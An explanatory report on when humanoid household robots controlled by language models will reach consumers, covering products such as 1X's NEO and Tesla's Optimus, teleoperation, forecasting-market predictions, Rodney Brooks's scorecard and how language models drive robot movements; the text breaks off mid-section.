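# When humanoid robots run by language models will reach consumers

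## What counts as a consumer humanoid robot, and what is on sale

A humanoid robot is a machine shaped like a person, with a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs. Honda unveiled a famous early one, ASIMO, in 2000, but for most of the time since then humanoids have stayed in laboratories, on stages and, lately, in factories. According to *1X* (Segal, 2025), a company profile from the research firm Contrary Research, they have moved closer to private homes because AI, robot hardware and energy systems all advanced during the same few years. The advances in AI include language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which let people instruct a robot in ordinary speech. In October 2025 the California company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a home humanoid that talks with its owner and does some housework. Other makers in the United States and China sell smaller or cheaper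 robots, or have promised rivals to NEO.

Whether humanoids have "reached consumers" depends on whether that means customers can order one, have received one, or own one that does chores without human control. A robot in someone's home may fold laundry only while an employee of its maker controls it remotely. Two forecasters can therefore seem to disagree by years when they are dating different events.

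### The basic terms

The usual argument for the human shape is that homes already have stairs, counters and door handles suited to a body of roughly our height and reach. Some makers replace the legs with a wheeled base, which removes most of the balance problem but leaves the robot unable to climb stairs. The SeeLight S1, from the Chinese company GigaAI, is a wheeled humanoid. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes one rolling to a counter in a model apartment in Wuhan, heating fried chicken in a microwave and serving breakfast in under eight minutes.

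A *consumer* humanoid is one that a private household can buy or rent. That excludes many machines listed as home robots. According to The Gadgeteer's *Home Robots in 2026* (2026), the two-armed Mirokai runs in commercial pilots at hospitals and hospitality businesses, and a similar machine called Aeo works under service contracts, mainly in Japanese facilities. Amazon sells Astro to households by invitation for $1,599, but it isn't a humanoid because it is a camera and a screen on wheels, with no arms.

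A companion robot is one that people buy at least partly for conversation and company, whether or not it does chores. NEO is on sale as both a housekeeper and a companion. In the launch statement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised that it would remember past conversations, track its owner's progress in language lessons and suggest dishes after looking at the ingredients on the counter, none of which requires hands. (Bernt Børnich is 1X's founder and chief executive.) In *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, Koetsier (2026) described a video in which a factory-reject NEO head with no body takes a spoken request for a movie and starts one on the television.

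A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. This training enables it to answer questions, follow instructions and write software, and most current models also take in images and sound. In language-model control of a robot, a model trained largely on text and images interprets a request and chooses the robot's actions, in outline or in detail. It might choose "go to the door, then open it" and leave the movements to other software, or it might work out where the hand should go next.

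In NEO's design, as Segal described it in 2025, a language model running outside the robot turns the owner's words into a structured command. A second, much smaller model called Redwood then combines that command with the camera images to produce the movements of the arms, legs and torso. Redwood has 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) and runs on the robot's own computer, so it keeps working where the internet connection is poor. Accounts of the language model differ. 1X advertises it as built in, while eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* describes the AI as a mix of OpenAI's models and 1X's own. Where the language model runs matters somewhat for forecasts, because a maker can replace one that runs elsewhere without changing the robot.

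In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, often using a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras. A company may use it to finish a task, to record training data, or to do both in one session. People in the room can easily overlook it, because a robot can chat fluently through a language model while a person elsewhere moves its arms.

### Three milestones

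"Arrival" can refer to at least three events.

- **First sales:** private buyers receive humanoids, even if these need human help.
- **Chore-capable robot:** a robot on sale does a range of chores in unfamiliar homes without human help.
- **Mass adoption:** millions of households own or rent a humanoid.

1X says its NEO robot can open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day, but gives laundry as an example of a job it may not be able to do. If an owner books a session in the app to have laundry folded, a 1X employee connects to the robot at the scheduled time to get it done. This counts as a first sale, because a private buyer has paid for and received a humanoid that has done housework. The robot does not count as chore-capable, because it needed the employee's help to fold the laundry.

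Something close to this example happened when Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* spent a day with NEO. According to a retelling in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), the robot loaded forks into a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and fetched water, and a 1X operator in a headset controlled it for all of these tasks.

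The milestones may also come in a different order. If small talking humanoids became a popular gift, millions of households could own one before any humanoid could reliably wash the dishes. Anyone forecasting mass adoption therefore has to specify what the robots are for.

### NEO, the humanoid for housework that a private buyer can order

By May 2026 NEO was the only humanoid home robot that The Gadgeteer could find open for pre-order in the United States. Buying one through Early Access costs $20,000, which includes priority delivery in 2026, a three-year warranty and premium support. A subscription costs $499 a month and ships later, and YugaTech describes it as a six-month lease. Six months would cost just under $3,000, and it would take about 40 months of payments to match the purchase price. A refundable $200 deposit holds a place in the queue for either option. The first deliveries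 are for the United States, and other countries are to follow from 2027.

For that money the buyer gets a robot that is 5 feet 6 inches (168 cm) tall and weighs 66 pounds (about 30 kg). According to Компьютерра, that is roughly half the weight of competing robots, and 1X kept it light for the sake of children and pets. Motors pull on tendons to move the joints, and a soft polymer lattice pads the body under a washable knitted suit. On its order page, *NEO*, 1X says the robot can lift 154 pounds, carry 55, and hold 18 with an arm. The last figure is probably the best guide to kitchen work. Each hand has 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. The battery lasts about four hours. NEO plugs itself in to charge, and six minutes of quick charging adds another hour.

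1X also says on the page that NEO "arrives with basic autonomy for early owners", and its abilities are supposed to grow with software updates. For chores the robot can't do on its own, 1X offers Scheduled Expert Mode, in which an expert can "remotely supervise" it. In the *Journal*'s test, the expert did the chore by controlling the robot remotely. Owners can also steer NEO themselves with a phone and a virtual-reality headset.

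During an Expert session, a stranger can see inside the owner's home. YugaTech reported that remote access requires the owner's permission and that the lights in NEO's "ears" change color while a person is steering. The Robot Report adds that owners can mark rooms as off limits and have faces blurred. Børnich has said openly that early buyers must accept that a 1X employee may see them and their home through the cameras, because the company needs the recordings to improve the product. Компьютерра's writer concludes that early customers are paying to have their apartments used as a training ground, which is a harsh but fair description of the data flow.

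### Has any customer received one?

1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), a progress report dated April 30, 2026, reports that customers booked 10,000 NEOs in the first five days, filling the company's planned production for a year. These bookings are weaker commitments than purchases. If every customer had paid only the refundable deposit, 1X would hold $2 million for robots with a total price of $200 million.

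Published accounts disagree about what has happened since. The summary of Segal's profile says that 1X "has started initial consumer deployments". But the profile was updated on September 25, 2025, a month before orders opened, so the line can hardly refer to people who ordered a NEO. It more likely refers to the employees and early test users who, as Segal notes further down, tried an older prototype. Компьютерра's headline of October 25, 2026 says that humanoids have finally come to apartments. The article reports orders, prices and a plan to start deliveries in 2026, and its accounts of NEO in use come from journalists' tests.

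1X's own statements suggest otherwise. In April, Børnich told customers who kept asking where their robot was that some would get one in 2026 and others later. The factory in Hayward, California, had by then begun full-scale production, but 1X was sending robots to its own team first, for development and for tests in employees' homes. The following month, the German technology site heise online gave the end of the year as the target for the first private customers in *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. On November 3, Koetsier still called NEO "upcoming" and cited the chief executive's promise of robots in homes by the end of the year. The people in that story who already had NEO parts at home were 1X staff.

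As of early December 2026, NEOs seem to be in some employees' homes, but neither 1X nor any large news outlet appears to have confirmed a delivery to a paying customer. A few unannounced deliveries are possible, and the company still has some weeks to keep its promise. Even if it does, the first customers will probably be a small part of the 10,000, since Børnich warned in April that some would have to wait.

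### What else a private buyer can get

Cheaper humanoids are easier to buy, mostly because their makers promise less. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells the G1 and the smaller R1, both about as tall as a child. They walk, dance and recover from a shove, but the basic versions lack working fingers, so they can't do housework. Noetix, also Chinese, makes the still smaller Bumi for children and classrooms. If these machines count, first sales have already happened, but whether they have happened for full-sized humanoids sold to do chores depends on NEO.

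A San Francisco startup offers the Nori A3 for $1,688, less than a tenth of NEO's price. Ghoshal (2026) reported in *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* that the company would assemble its second batch, 100 robots, in the fall of 2026. The A3 suits people who want to train and customize a robot themselves, and is closer to a kit for enthusiasts than to an appliance.

The best-known companies are further from selling a home humanoid. Elon Musk told investors in October 2026 that Tesla would deliver its Optimus humanoid to outside customers around the end of 2027. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that those customers will be companies with dangerous or repetitive industrial jobs, so households would have to wait longer. Figure showed its laundry-folding Figure 03 a few weeks before NEO's launch, but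 Ulanoff noted at the time, in *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*, that the first release would not be ready for home use. Tuesday Labs is targeting 2028 or later for its Voxel.

| Robot | Price | Delivery status | Who or what controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 and R1 | From $16,000 and $5,900 at launch | On sale, chiefly to developers and laboratories | A person with a hand-held remote, or the buyer's own software |
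| Noetix Bumi | 9,998 yuan (about $1,400) at launch | Orders opened in China in late 2025 | Spoken commands and simple programs that the user assembles |
| SeeLight S1 (wheeled) | — | First 100 in household trials, June 2026 | Its own software, on spoken request |
| Nori A3 | $1,688 | Second batch of 100 planned for fall 2026 | Software that the owner trains and customizes |
| Tesla Optimus | — | Companies first, around the end of 2027 | Tesla's own AI, still in development |
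| Figure 03 | — | First release not meant for homes (as of late 2025) | Figure's own AI model, Helix |
| Tuesday Labs Voxel | — | Aimed at 2028 or later | — |

An announced release date is weak evidence that a consumer robot will go on sale. Samsung planned to sell Ballie, a rolling robot with a projector, in the summer of 2025, but missed the date. The Gadgeteer found that by May 2026 the sign-up page led to an ordinary projector. Industry totals are also a poor measure of consumer sales. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped so far in 2026, according to the trade index HumanoidMegaHub, but theme parks, shops and other public venues drove most of the recent growth.

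Consumers can also hire a humanoid instead of buying one. Tau Robotics charges $30 an hour for a humanoid housekeeper in San Francisco. De La Cruz (2026) reports in *Present-Day Developments* that a customer was satisfied with the cleaning and that a human operator was steering the robot remotely. In *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, Frandino (2026) wrote for Reuters that such a service is a bet that humanoids can cope with cluttered and unpredictable homes where earlier machines struggled. When an operator steers the robot, however, a successful visit is evidence about the body and the remote link but little evidence about the AI.

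### What must hold before a milestone is met

The makers repeatedly cite five conditions when they explain what is holding them up. The robot's control system has to turn an instruction like "put the dishes away" into the right movements. The robot has to do the task reliably, on an ordinary day, in a kitchen it has never seen. Its body has to be safe around people and pets. A factory has to be able to build it in quantity, and it has to sell at a price people will pay.

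Success on one of these can hide failure on another. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, wrote that NEO's hands have touch sensing, force control and water resistance, but judged that everyday chores would have to wait for reliable autonomy. Musk's list for Optimus includes the AI, the hands and durability, since a robot that wears out after a month of use isn't a viable product at any price.

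Because all five conditions must hold together, a milestone is reached only when the slowest one is met. If each had an 80% chance of being in place by a given year, and they were independent, the chance that all five were in place would be about 33% (0.8^5). In reality they are linked, because a robot that works better can sell for more and a larger factory can bring the price down. The true figure would be somewhat higher than 33%, but still well under 80%.

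What it takes to meet each condition depends on the milestone. For first sales, a remote operator can substitute for control and reliability, and a few thousand enthusiasts willing to pay $20,000 are enough buyers. For a chore-capable robot, an operator can't be used as a substitute. Mass adoption of robots for housework could in theory rely on operators, but they would be expensive. If an hour of an operator's time cost what Tau charges its customers, NEO's $499 monthly fee would cover less than 17 hours of help and leave nothing to pay for the robot.

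## What forecasters predict and how past predictions fared

Predicted dates for home humanoids come from forecasting websites, banks and the companies that hope to sell the robots. Hardly any of these forecasters use terms like "first sales", "chore-capable robot" or "mass adoption", so readers have to work out from the fine print which milestone a date refers to. Some widely quoted dates don't refer to any of these milestones.

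### How the fine print decides what a date means

On Metaculus, a forecasting website, volunteers give probabilities or dates for future events, and the site combines them into one community forecast. On Manifold, users bet play money on an outcome, and the current price serves as the estimated probability. Each question has resolution criteria, the rules for deciding the outcome. These can be much easier or harder to meet than the question's title suggests.

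Accrue ran a prediction market on whether Tesla would release a humanoid for consumers by June 30, 2026. It would have resolved Yes if Tesla had put up an official page where the public could pay a deposit, even if it had not shipped any robots. By that standard, 1X released NEO on the day it began taking deposits.

Metaculus' *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* resolves Yes if, by the end of 2027, Tesla makes a thousand humanoids of an identical model that can walk, pick things up and carry them under AI control, with no person steering. Tesla could keep all thousand in its own factories and sell none. The question therefore isn't about any of the three milestones, although it is easy to misread as a forecast about robots for sale.

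Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* has much more demanding criteria and a deadline of January 1, 2030. The robot must navigate a variety of homes, including multi-level ones, without running into pets or furniture. It must do at least five complete chores from a list covering cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, plant care and pet care. The results must be as good as most people's, though the robot may take up to five times as long. It may fail at no more than 5% of chores, and any mistake that a person has to fix counts as a failure. Independent reviews or case studies from real homes must confirm all of this.

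A robot that passed might still annoy its owner. If it did five chores a day and failed at 5% of them, someone would have to help it about once every four days. Traders on Manifold pointed out in the comments that a single developed robot would be enough. A laboratory could therefore meet the criteria with a machine that nobody can buy, so a Yes would fall just short of the chore-capable milestone. The criteria also don't require a human shape.

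The meaning of a forecast's words can also change before the event. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has built humanoids since 1992. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) has a separate category for events that seem to have happened but depend on hidden human help. Driverless taxis are the main example. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but staff in a control center answer the cars' requests for advice, and gig workers close doors that customers leave open. Brooks expects the meaning of "humanoid" to broaden too, as makers replace feet with wheels and vary the number of arms but keep the name. A home robot that relies on teleoperation would cause a similar dispute over whether a forecast had come true, unless the forecast's criteria exclude such robots.

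### When the first robots might go on sale

Metaculus opened the question *When will "Tesla Bots" be available to US consumers?* (2021) three days after Tesla announced its humanoid in August 2021. In August 2025, the median forecast from 161 participants was August 13, 2029. The middle half of the probability ran from August 2027 to January 2034, and 13% fell after 2039. By October, the median had moved earlier, to May 23, 2029, and the middle half ran from July 2027 to June 2033, according to figures Metaculus shows beside a related 2024 question.

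This forecast covers only the first sales of one company's robot. It was made a year before Musk said that Tesla would deliver to outside companies first, around the end of 2027. His statement nearly rules out consumer sales before 2028, to which the forecast gave a probability of roughly 30%. Removing those dates and leaving the rest of the forecast unchanged moves the median to about 2031. That may be too late, because Tesla has since started production.

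Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* is another first-sales forecast, covering any maker's robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. In October 2025, about 70 forecasters put the chance at roughly 45%. By July 2026, 112 forecasters put it at 74%. Their reasons included progress in learning from video, support from the Chinese government and the collapse of prices as Chinese factories expanded, but they noted that robots still need human teleoperation to learn complex tasks.

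The rise is large, but it is weak evidence of progress on housework. Many humanoids already cost less than $20,000 (NEO, at exactly that price, would just miss the limit), so the outcome depends mainly on how much learning from video a robot must demonstrate. Forecasters listed uncertainty about the criteria as a reason for a higher forecast, presumably because a lenient judge could accept a robot that learns something simple.

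### When a robot might do the housework

Manifold's household-robot market gave a 67% chance in January 2025, 52% in July, 53% in November and 49% in December. By then, 640 people had traded on it.

In a prediction market with a fixed deadline, the probability should fall slightly each month that the event doesn't happen. If the chance per year had stayed constant, the probability would have fallen from 67% with five years left to about 59% with four years left. It fell to 49%, which suggests that traders also became more pessimistic during 2025. That year, 1X opened orders for NEO and told customers that an employee might have to operate it.

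Metaculus has a question with almost the same title but no deadline. In autumn 2025, its 53 forecasters gave a median date of August 2032 for the development of a reliable and general household robot, with the middle half of the probability falling between April 2029 and June 2038. That implies about a 30% chance before 2030, while Manifold's traders gave about 50% at the time. A gap this large on nearly the same event suggests that neither forecast is very reliable to the nearest year.

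Some of the Metaculus forecasts were probably also stale. One forecast at the time, for when a machine would match a kindergartner at building with LEGO, still had a quarter of its probability before April 28, 2025, a date that had already passed. Some of the 219 participants had apparently never updated their answers.

Forecasts can differ more between chores than between forecasting websites. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) forecasts when a robot that can change a baby's diaper safely and unassisted will go on sale. In late 2025 the median was July 2041, nine years after the median for the general household robot, although only 18 people had answered. A year earlier it had been June 2040, so the expected wait had stayed about the same. The coffee test, proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, is easier. A robot has to enter an unfamiliar house, find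 the kitchen and make a cup of coffee. In May 2026 forecasters on Manifold gave a 73% chance that a robot would do this before 2029. The test covers one task in one visit, so passing it would be only a step toward the chore-capable milestone.

Newer forecasts suggest that the 2032 median may be out of date. *Questions by exmateriae* lists several questions from the Epoch AI Robotics Series, named after a research group that studies trends in AI. One is about when general-purpose robots will be able to build a small house on their own. In early December 2026 the estimate was August 2032, the same month that the older forecast gave for a household robot, though building a house is surely harder than doing the laundry and the dishes. Forecasters probably became more optimistic about robots during 2026, and the 16 people who answered the newer question are probably also more optimistic than the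 53 who answered the older one.

### When millions of homes might have one

For the mass-adoption milestone, the same series includes a question on whether robotics will spread widely through US households before 2033. Forecasters predict how many criteria on a list will hold by then. In early December 2026, the forecast was 3.77 criteria, based on 18 forecasters.

Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) covers robots sold for domestic tasks before 2031. In October 2025, the estimate was 3.47 million units, which would put mass adoption at around 2030. However, only 23 forecasters contributed, and the estimate is hard to reconcile with other forecasts from the same period. In December 2025, Manifold's *Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?* stood at 76%, with 19 traders. If households alone were likely to buy more than three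 million robots by the end of 2030, it should be close to certain that one million would be manufactured for all purposes by the end of 2032.

Bank of America's forecast is also lower. *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank expects makers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. If shipments grew at a constant yearly rate between those figures, they would total about 2.4 million over the five years, for all uses. That is a million fewer than the Metaculus forecasters expected for housework alone.

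The bank also expects most of the early robots to go to workplaces. It cites projections from Counterpoint Research in which warehouses, car plants and other factories account for 72% of humanoids by 2027, and shops and services for another 12%. That leaves at most 16% for homes and everything else, which would be tens of thousands of machines on the bank's figures. Lichtenberg dates robots that unload trucks to 2027 but calls the household humanoid "a 2040s story".

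The bank predicts three billion humanoids in 2060, with 62% of them in homes. It reasons that because workforces are aging, employers can't fill jobs and wages are rising, a robot could be worth buying before it fully matches a person. The bank also expects the cost of parts for a Chinese-made humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to less than $17,000 by 2030.

The bank's forecast of 1.9 billion robots in homes in 2060 gives little indication of when mass adoption will begin. If the number doubled every two years until then, it would be just under two million in 2040. If it doubled every three years, it would reach that level a decade earlier, in 2030.

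The forecast of 90,000 humanoids for 2026, the part that can be checked soonest, looks too high. By the Counterpoint count described earlier, makers had shipped a little over 38,000 so far in 2026. Unless that count leaves out much of the year, the total will fall well short of the forecast.

### What the companies promise

Sellers give earlier dates than most outsiders. In March 2026, according to Lichtenberg, Musk was aiming to sell Optimus to the public by the end of 2027. By October, that target applied to industrial customers, with households to come later, though Musk did not explicitly cancel the public sales. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, said that Tesla's quarterly report disclosed no output, orders or revenue for the robot, and that nobody should expect large-scale sales in 2027.

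Musk was slightly more optimistic at Tesla's annual meeting on December 3. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that he expects a useful Optimus to be made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) describes this as a production target, which Tesla could meet without selling any robots to households.

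Other promises are much more ambitious. Brooks cites the chief executive of a humanoid company who expects the robots to be in 10% of US households by 2030. That would mean robots in about 13 million homes, more than five times the number of humanoids Bank of America expects to be shipped worldwide by then. In March 2025, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told journalists that useful humanoids were "a few-years-away problem" and less than five years off, according to Scientific American. Six months later, Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Both men have a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia sells chips to robot makers and Brooks runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots.

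The table sorts the main forecasts by milestone.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1X, 2026 | NEO in customers' homes | By the end of 2026 | First sales |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Tesla robots on sale to US consumers | May 2029 | First sales, one maker |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Robot that learns from video, under $20,000, before 2030 | 74% | First sales, any shape |
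| Manifold, December 2025 | Reliable household robot before 2030 | 49% | Chore-capable, but need not be on sale |
| Metaculus, autumn 2025 | Reliable household robot | August 2032 | Chore-capable, but need not be on sale |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031 | 3.47 million | Mass adoption |
| exmateriae, December 2026 | Spread of robotics in US households before 2033 | 3.77 criteria | Mass adoption |
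| Bank of America, March 2026 | Humanoids in homes in 2060 | About 1.9 billion | Mass adoption |
| Musk, October 2026 | Optimus deliveries to other companies | Around the end of 2027 | None, since no households are involved |

Most of the websites' forecasts are about a year old, so they predate the start of Optimus production and the advances in AI during 2026.

### How Musk's dates for Optimus have moved

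Tesla met its first deadline for a humanoid robot. Musk said when announcing the robot in August 2021 that a prototype would probably be ready in 2022, and that year one shuffled across a stage and waved. At the 2022 demonstration, according to the background notes on Metaculus, he said the robot could cost $20,000 within three to five years, or between 2025 and 2027.

The dates for mass-producing the robot have fared worse. In July 2024, Fortune (2024) was already reporting a delay. According to *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the plan at the time was to begin low production by 2025 for Tesla's own factories and "hopefully" reach high production in 2026 for other companies.

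By September 2024, Metaculus forecasters were doubting those dates. In October 2026, other companies were expected to get their first robots around the end of 2027. That date had slipped by one to two years since September 2024, or between about six and nearly twelve months per year. If it keeps slipping by six months per year, the 14 months that remained in October 2026 will take about 28, and the first outside companies will get their robots in early 2029. Households would wait longer.

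Tesla has been late before, with the Model 3, which it eventually made in huge numbers. Musk wanted the company to build 5,000 a week by December 2017, and it reached that rate about half a year late, in the summer of 2018. Tesla had already been making cars for years by then, but for Optimus, Musk wrote in January 2026, "almost everything is new", so production would at first be agonizingly slow and eventually "insanely fast".

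The doubters may be wrong about production, however. In June 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Tesla only a 10% chance of making a thousand identical humanoids by the end of 2027. That rose to 18% in October, and an apparently later reading is 33%, after a jump of 15 points in one week. Lambert reports that Tesla now intends to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practice tasks and generate training data in what it calls the Optimus Academy, and even 1,000 of them would meet the forecast's threshold.

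Two of the other conditions are less certain. A judge would have to decide how many of the robots are "identical" and whether they really work without human control. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that Tesla describes the robots now leaving the line as its first of production quality, but that Musk said parts of the design are still changing. Forecasters were quite possibly too pessimistic about how many robots Tesla would make and too optimistic about when anyone could buy one.

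Forecasters have similarly distinguished between one company and a whole country. In October 2025 they gave a 95% chance that China would mass-produce humanoids by the end of that year. A delay at Tesla is therefore weak evidence of when some humanoid will be on sale, since customers can buy one from another maker.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has promised to grade them every year until 2050. Some give the earliest year an event could happen, some the latest, and some both. Several concern abilities a home robot needs.

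One of Brooks's predictions concerns a robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In a mid-2026 update, he wrote that the product dates were "in real danger" because nobody had yet demonstrated the ability in a laboratory. The "homes" in companies' videos are movie sets with wide, clear walkways and no people around. Brooks also predicted that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040.

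Many readers in 2018 thought Brooks's list of predictions was very pessimistic. Eight years later, Brooks judged that it had held up well and had been, if anything, a little too optimistic. He had thought a laboratory robot might carry a package from a van to the inside of a front door as early as 2025, but nobody had demonstrated one that could. He had also predicted that a robot that helps elderly people in and out of bed, onto the toilet and in the bath would come no earlier than 2028. In mid-2026 he marked that prediction as correct 18 months early, because no company had a solid demonstration of even one of those tasks.

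Brooks's record is impressive, but the form of his predictions makes it look better than it is. A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2030 can be wrong only if it happens sooner, so Brooks will be right even if a robot that can handle a cluttered home never appears. He admits that his dates for human flights to Mars now seem wildly optimistic but will still count as "not wrong" when they pass.

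Predicting that something will happen by a certain date is a harder test, and Brooks did well on a notable one. In 2018, Brooks expected a widely recognized "next big thing" in AI, beyond the methods of the time, to arrive between 2023 and 2027, and thought that the key research paper already existed. Language models fit that description and arrived in 2023. Brooks admits to being lucky with the date and to not foreseeing what the big thing would be.

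Brooks has also underestimated progress. He did not foresee the growth in SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches, from a total of 46 by the start of 2018 to 582 by the start of 2026, or about 38% a year. The January 2026 scorecard also lists humanoids' failings, and the list already seems partly out of date. Two of the listed failings are that their batteries last minutes rather than hours and that they can't recharge themselves, but 1X says NEO does better on both. Other items have held up better, including the observation that companies' plans for home robots all relied on a remote operator.

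Brooks predicts that through 2036 the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands, and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous for people to stand near unless makers invent new kinds of mechanism. He bases the first prediction on engineering arguments about touch and the second on arguments about falls. These predictions are bolder than the older ones because a single good product could refute them. If they are right, no humanoid with legs will be able to do chores in ordinary family homes before 2036, though one on wheels might.

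AI100's *Home Robots 2030 (Annotated)* comes from a long-running Stanford study of AI, whose 2016 expert panel was more hopeful than Brooks. The panel saw signs that the slow spread of home robots would speed up within fifteen years. It pointed to phone-chip makers, whose small, cheap processors outperformed the supercomputers of less than a decade before. The panel was right that computing power would become cheap, and ten years later this allows NEO's movement model to run on a computer inside the robot. But cheap computing has not yet produced a general household helper, so the cost of computing was evidently not the only obstacle.

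### Why AI forecasts have been too slow while robot dates slip

Language models have recently learned to write software and solve mathematical problems sooner than most people who forecast AI in general expected, while delivery dates for humanoid robots keep moving back. These opposite errors don't conflict, because AI forecasters and the people who announce robots are predicting different things.

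Much of the difference comes from data. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) explains that training on very large amounts of data drove the recent acceleration in AI, and that robotics faces data problems that digital text does not. Developers of language models could start with text that people had already written, but nobody had kept a comparable record of what hands feel and do while loading a dishwasher. Tesla collects driving data from its customers' cars every day but has no such fleet of robots, so it plans to build thousands of them for practice. A robotics company may therefore have to build robots before it can collect the data needed to make them worth buying.

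In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks distinguishes how fast research advances, how fast hype grows, how fast a technology is deployed at scale and how fast it changes the economy. He argues that forecasters go wrong when they see fast progress on one of these and assume the others will match it. Even software, which costs almost nothing to copy, has typically taken 20 years or more to spread, he argues, and hardware takes longer.

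Self-driving cars are the case Brooks knows best. In 1987 Brooks watched a talk about one driving on a freeway near Munich, and in 2012 rode in a predecessor of Waymo's cars. In 2026 Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a small fraction of the city's cars.

ChatGPT is an obvious exception to the 20-year rule. It spread around the world within a few years because its users already owned the phones and computers they needed. Households don't already own humanoid bodies, and *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts from the premise that companies would still have to manufacture them even after a large leap in robots' abilities.

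AI forecasts also usually concern whether a model can do something once, under test conditions. A home robot's delivery date depends on meeting all five conditions for a milestone at once. Tesla would still have missed its deadline no matter how early it solved the AI, because the hands and the robot's durability also needed work.

Unlike Metaculus users, companies also have a motive to announce early dates, which may attract customers, employees and investors. Musk has said that Optimus will one day make up 80% of Tesla's value, and Quiroz-Gutierrez credits such visions with part of the recovery in Tesla's share price during 2025, when its car business was struggling.

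Several other founders tried to lower expectations in a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that Brooks quotes. One of them, Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, a hand-held computer that Apple launched long before the technology was ready. Such cautious statements rarely include a date, so optimists supply a disproportionate share of the predicted dates.

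The two kinds of forecast therefore need different corrections. Adding one or two years to a maker's delivery date would match Tesla's record on Optimus, but may be too little for a robot whose design is still changing. Adding the same delay to a forecast of what robot software will be able to do would be a mistake, because recent ones have mostly predicted progress too late. The forecasters who raised their estimate from 45% to 74% in nine months for a cheap robot that learns from video seem to be adjusting for this.

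## How language models control a robot

Language models affect control more directly than the other four conditions for a home humanoid. If an owner says "put the cup in the sink," the robot's software has to work out which cup the owner means, move the robot to it, close the fingers in the right place and respond if the cup slips. In the oldest approach, the language model only plans the steps, and other software controls the movements. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers train further on robot data, output the movements directly. Since September 2026, researchers have also let a general-purpose model not built for robots decide where the hands should go.

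### A language model that plans the steps

Google researchers released a system called SayCan in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). The robot had a library of trained skills, such as finding an object or picking it up. The language model received the owner's request and helped choose which skill the robot should use next.

For each skill, SayCan multiplied the language model's estimate of how useful the skill would be as the next step by a separately trained estimate of how likely it was to succeed from the robot's current position. In an invented example, a robot is in a hallway with no cup in view. "Pick up the cup" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.05 for feasibility, which makes 0.03. "Find a cup" might score 0.3 and 0.9, which makes 0.27, so the robot would look for a cup first.

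The language model supplied general knowledge that nobody had to program. Asked to clean up a spill, it could infer that the robot should fetch a rag and that a placemat would be a poor substitute. But it only chose each skill to run, and had no influence on how the hand then moved. If the grasping skill knocked a cup over, a correct plan didn't help. For many real tasks, producing the movements was harder than choosing the skills.

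1X's NEO, with its separate language model and Redwood movement model, still divides the work in a similar way.

### A model that outputs the movements

In 2023 Google researchers built RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA). They took a language model that could already interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The model had already learned what cups and sinks look like, and the demonstrations connected that knowledge to movements. RT-2 takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs numbers that give the position and rotation of the gripper at the end of the robot's arm. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats.

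RT-2's main weakness was speed. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced one to three commands a second. A cup that slips from a hand 90 cm above the floor lands in about 0.4 seconds, often before the robot receives its next command.

Later VLAs output many small steps at once. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robot company Galbot used one of these VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5. On one set of tasks, π0.5 proposed 50 steps at a time. On two other sets, the robot carried out 30 to 50 steps a second. At those rates, 50 steps would take one to two seconds.

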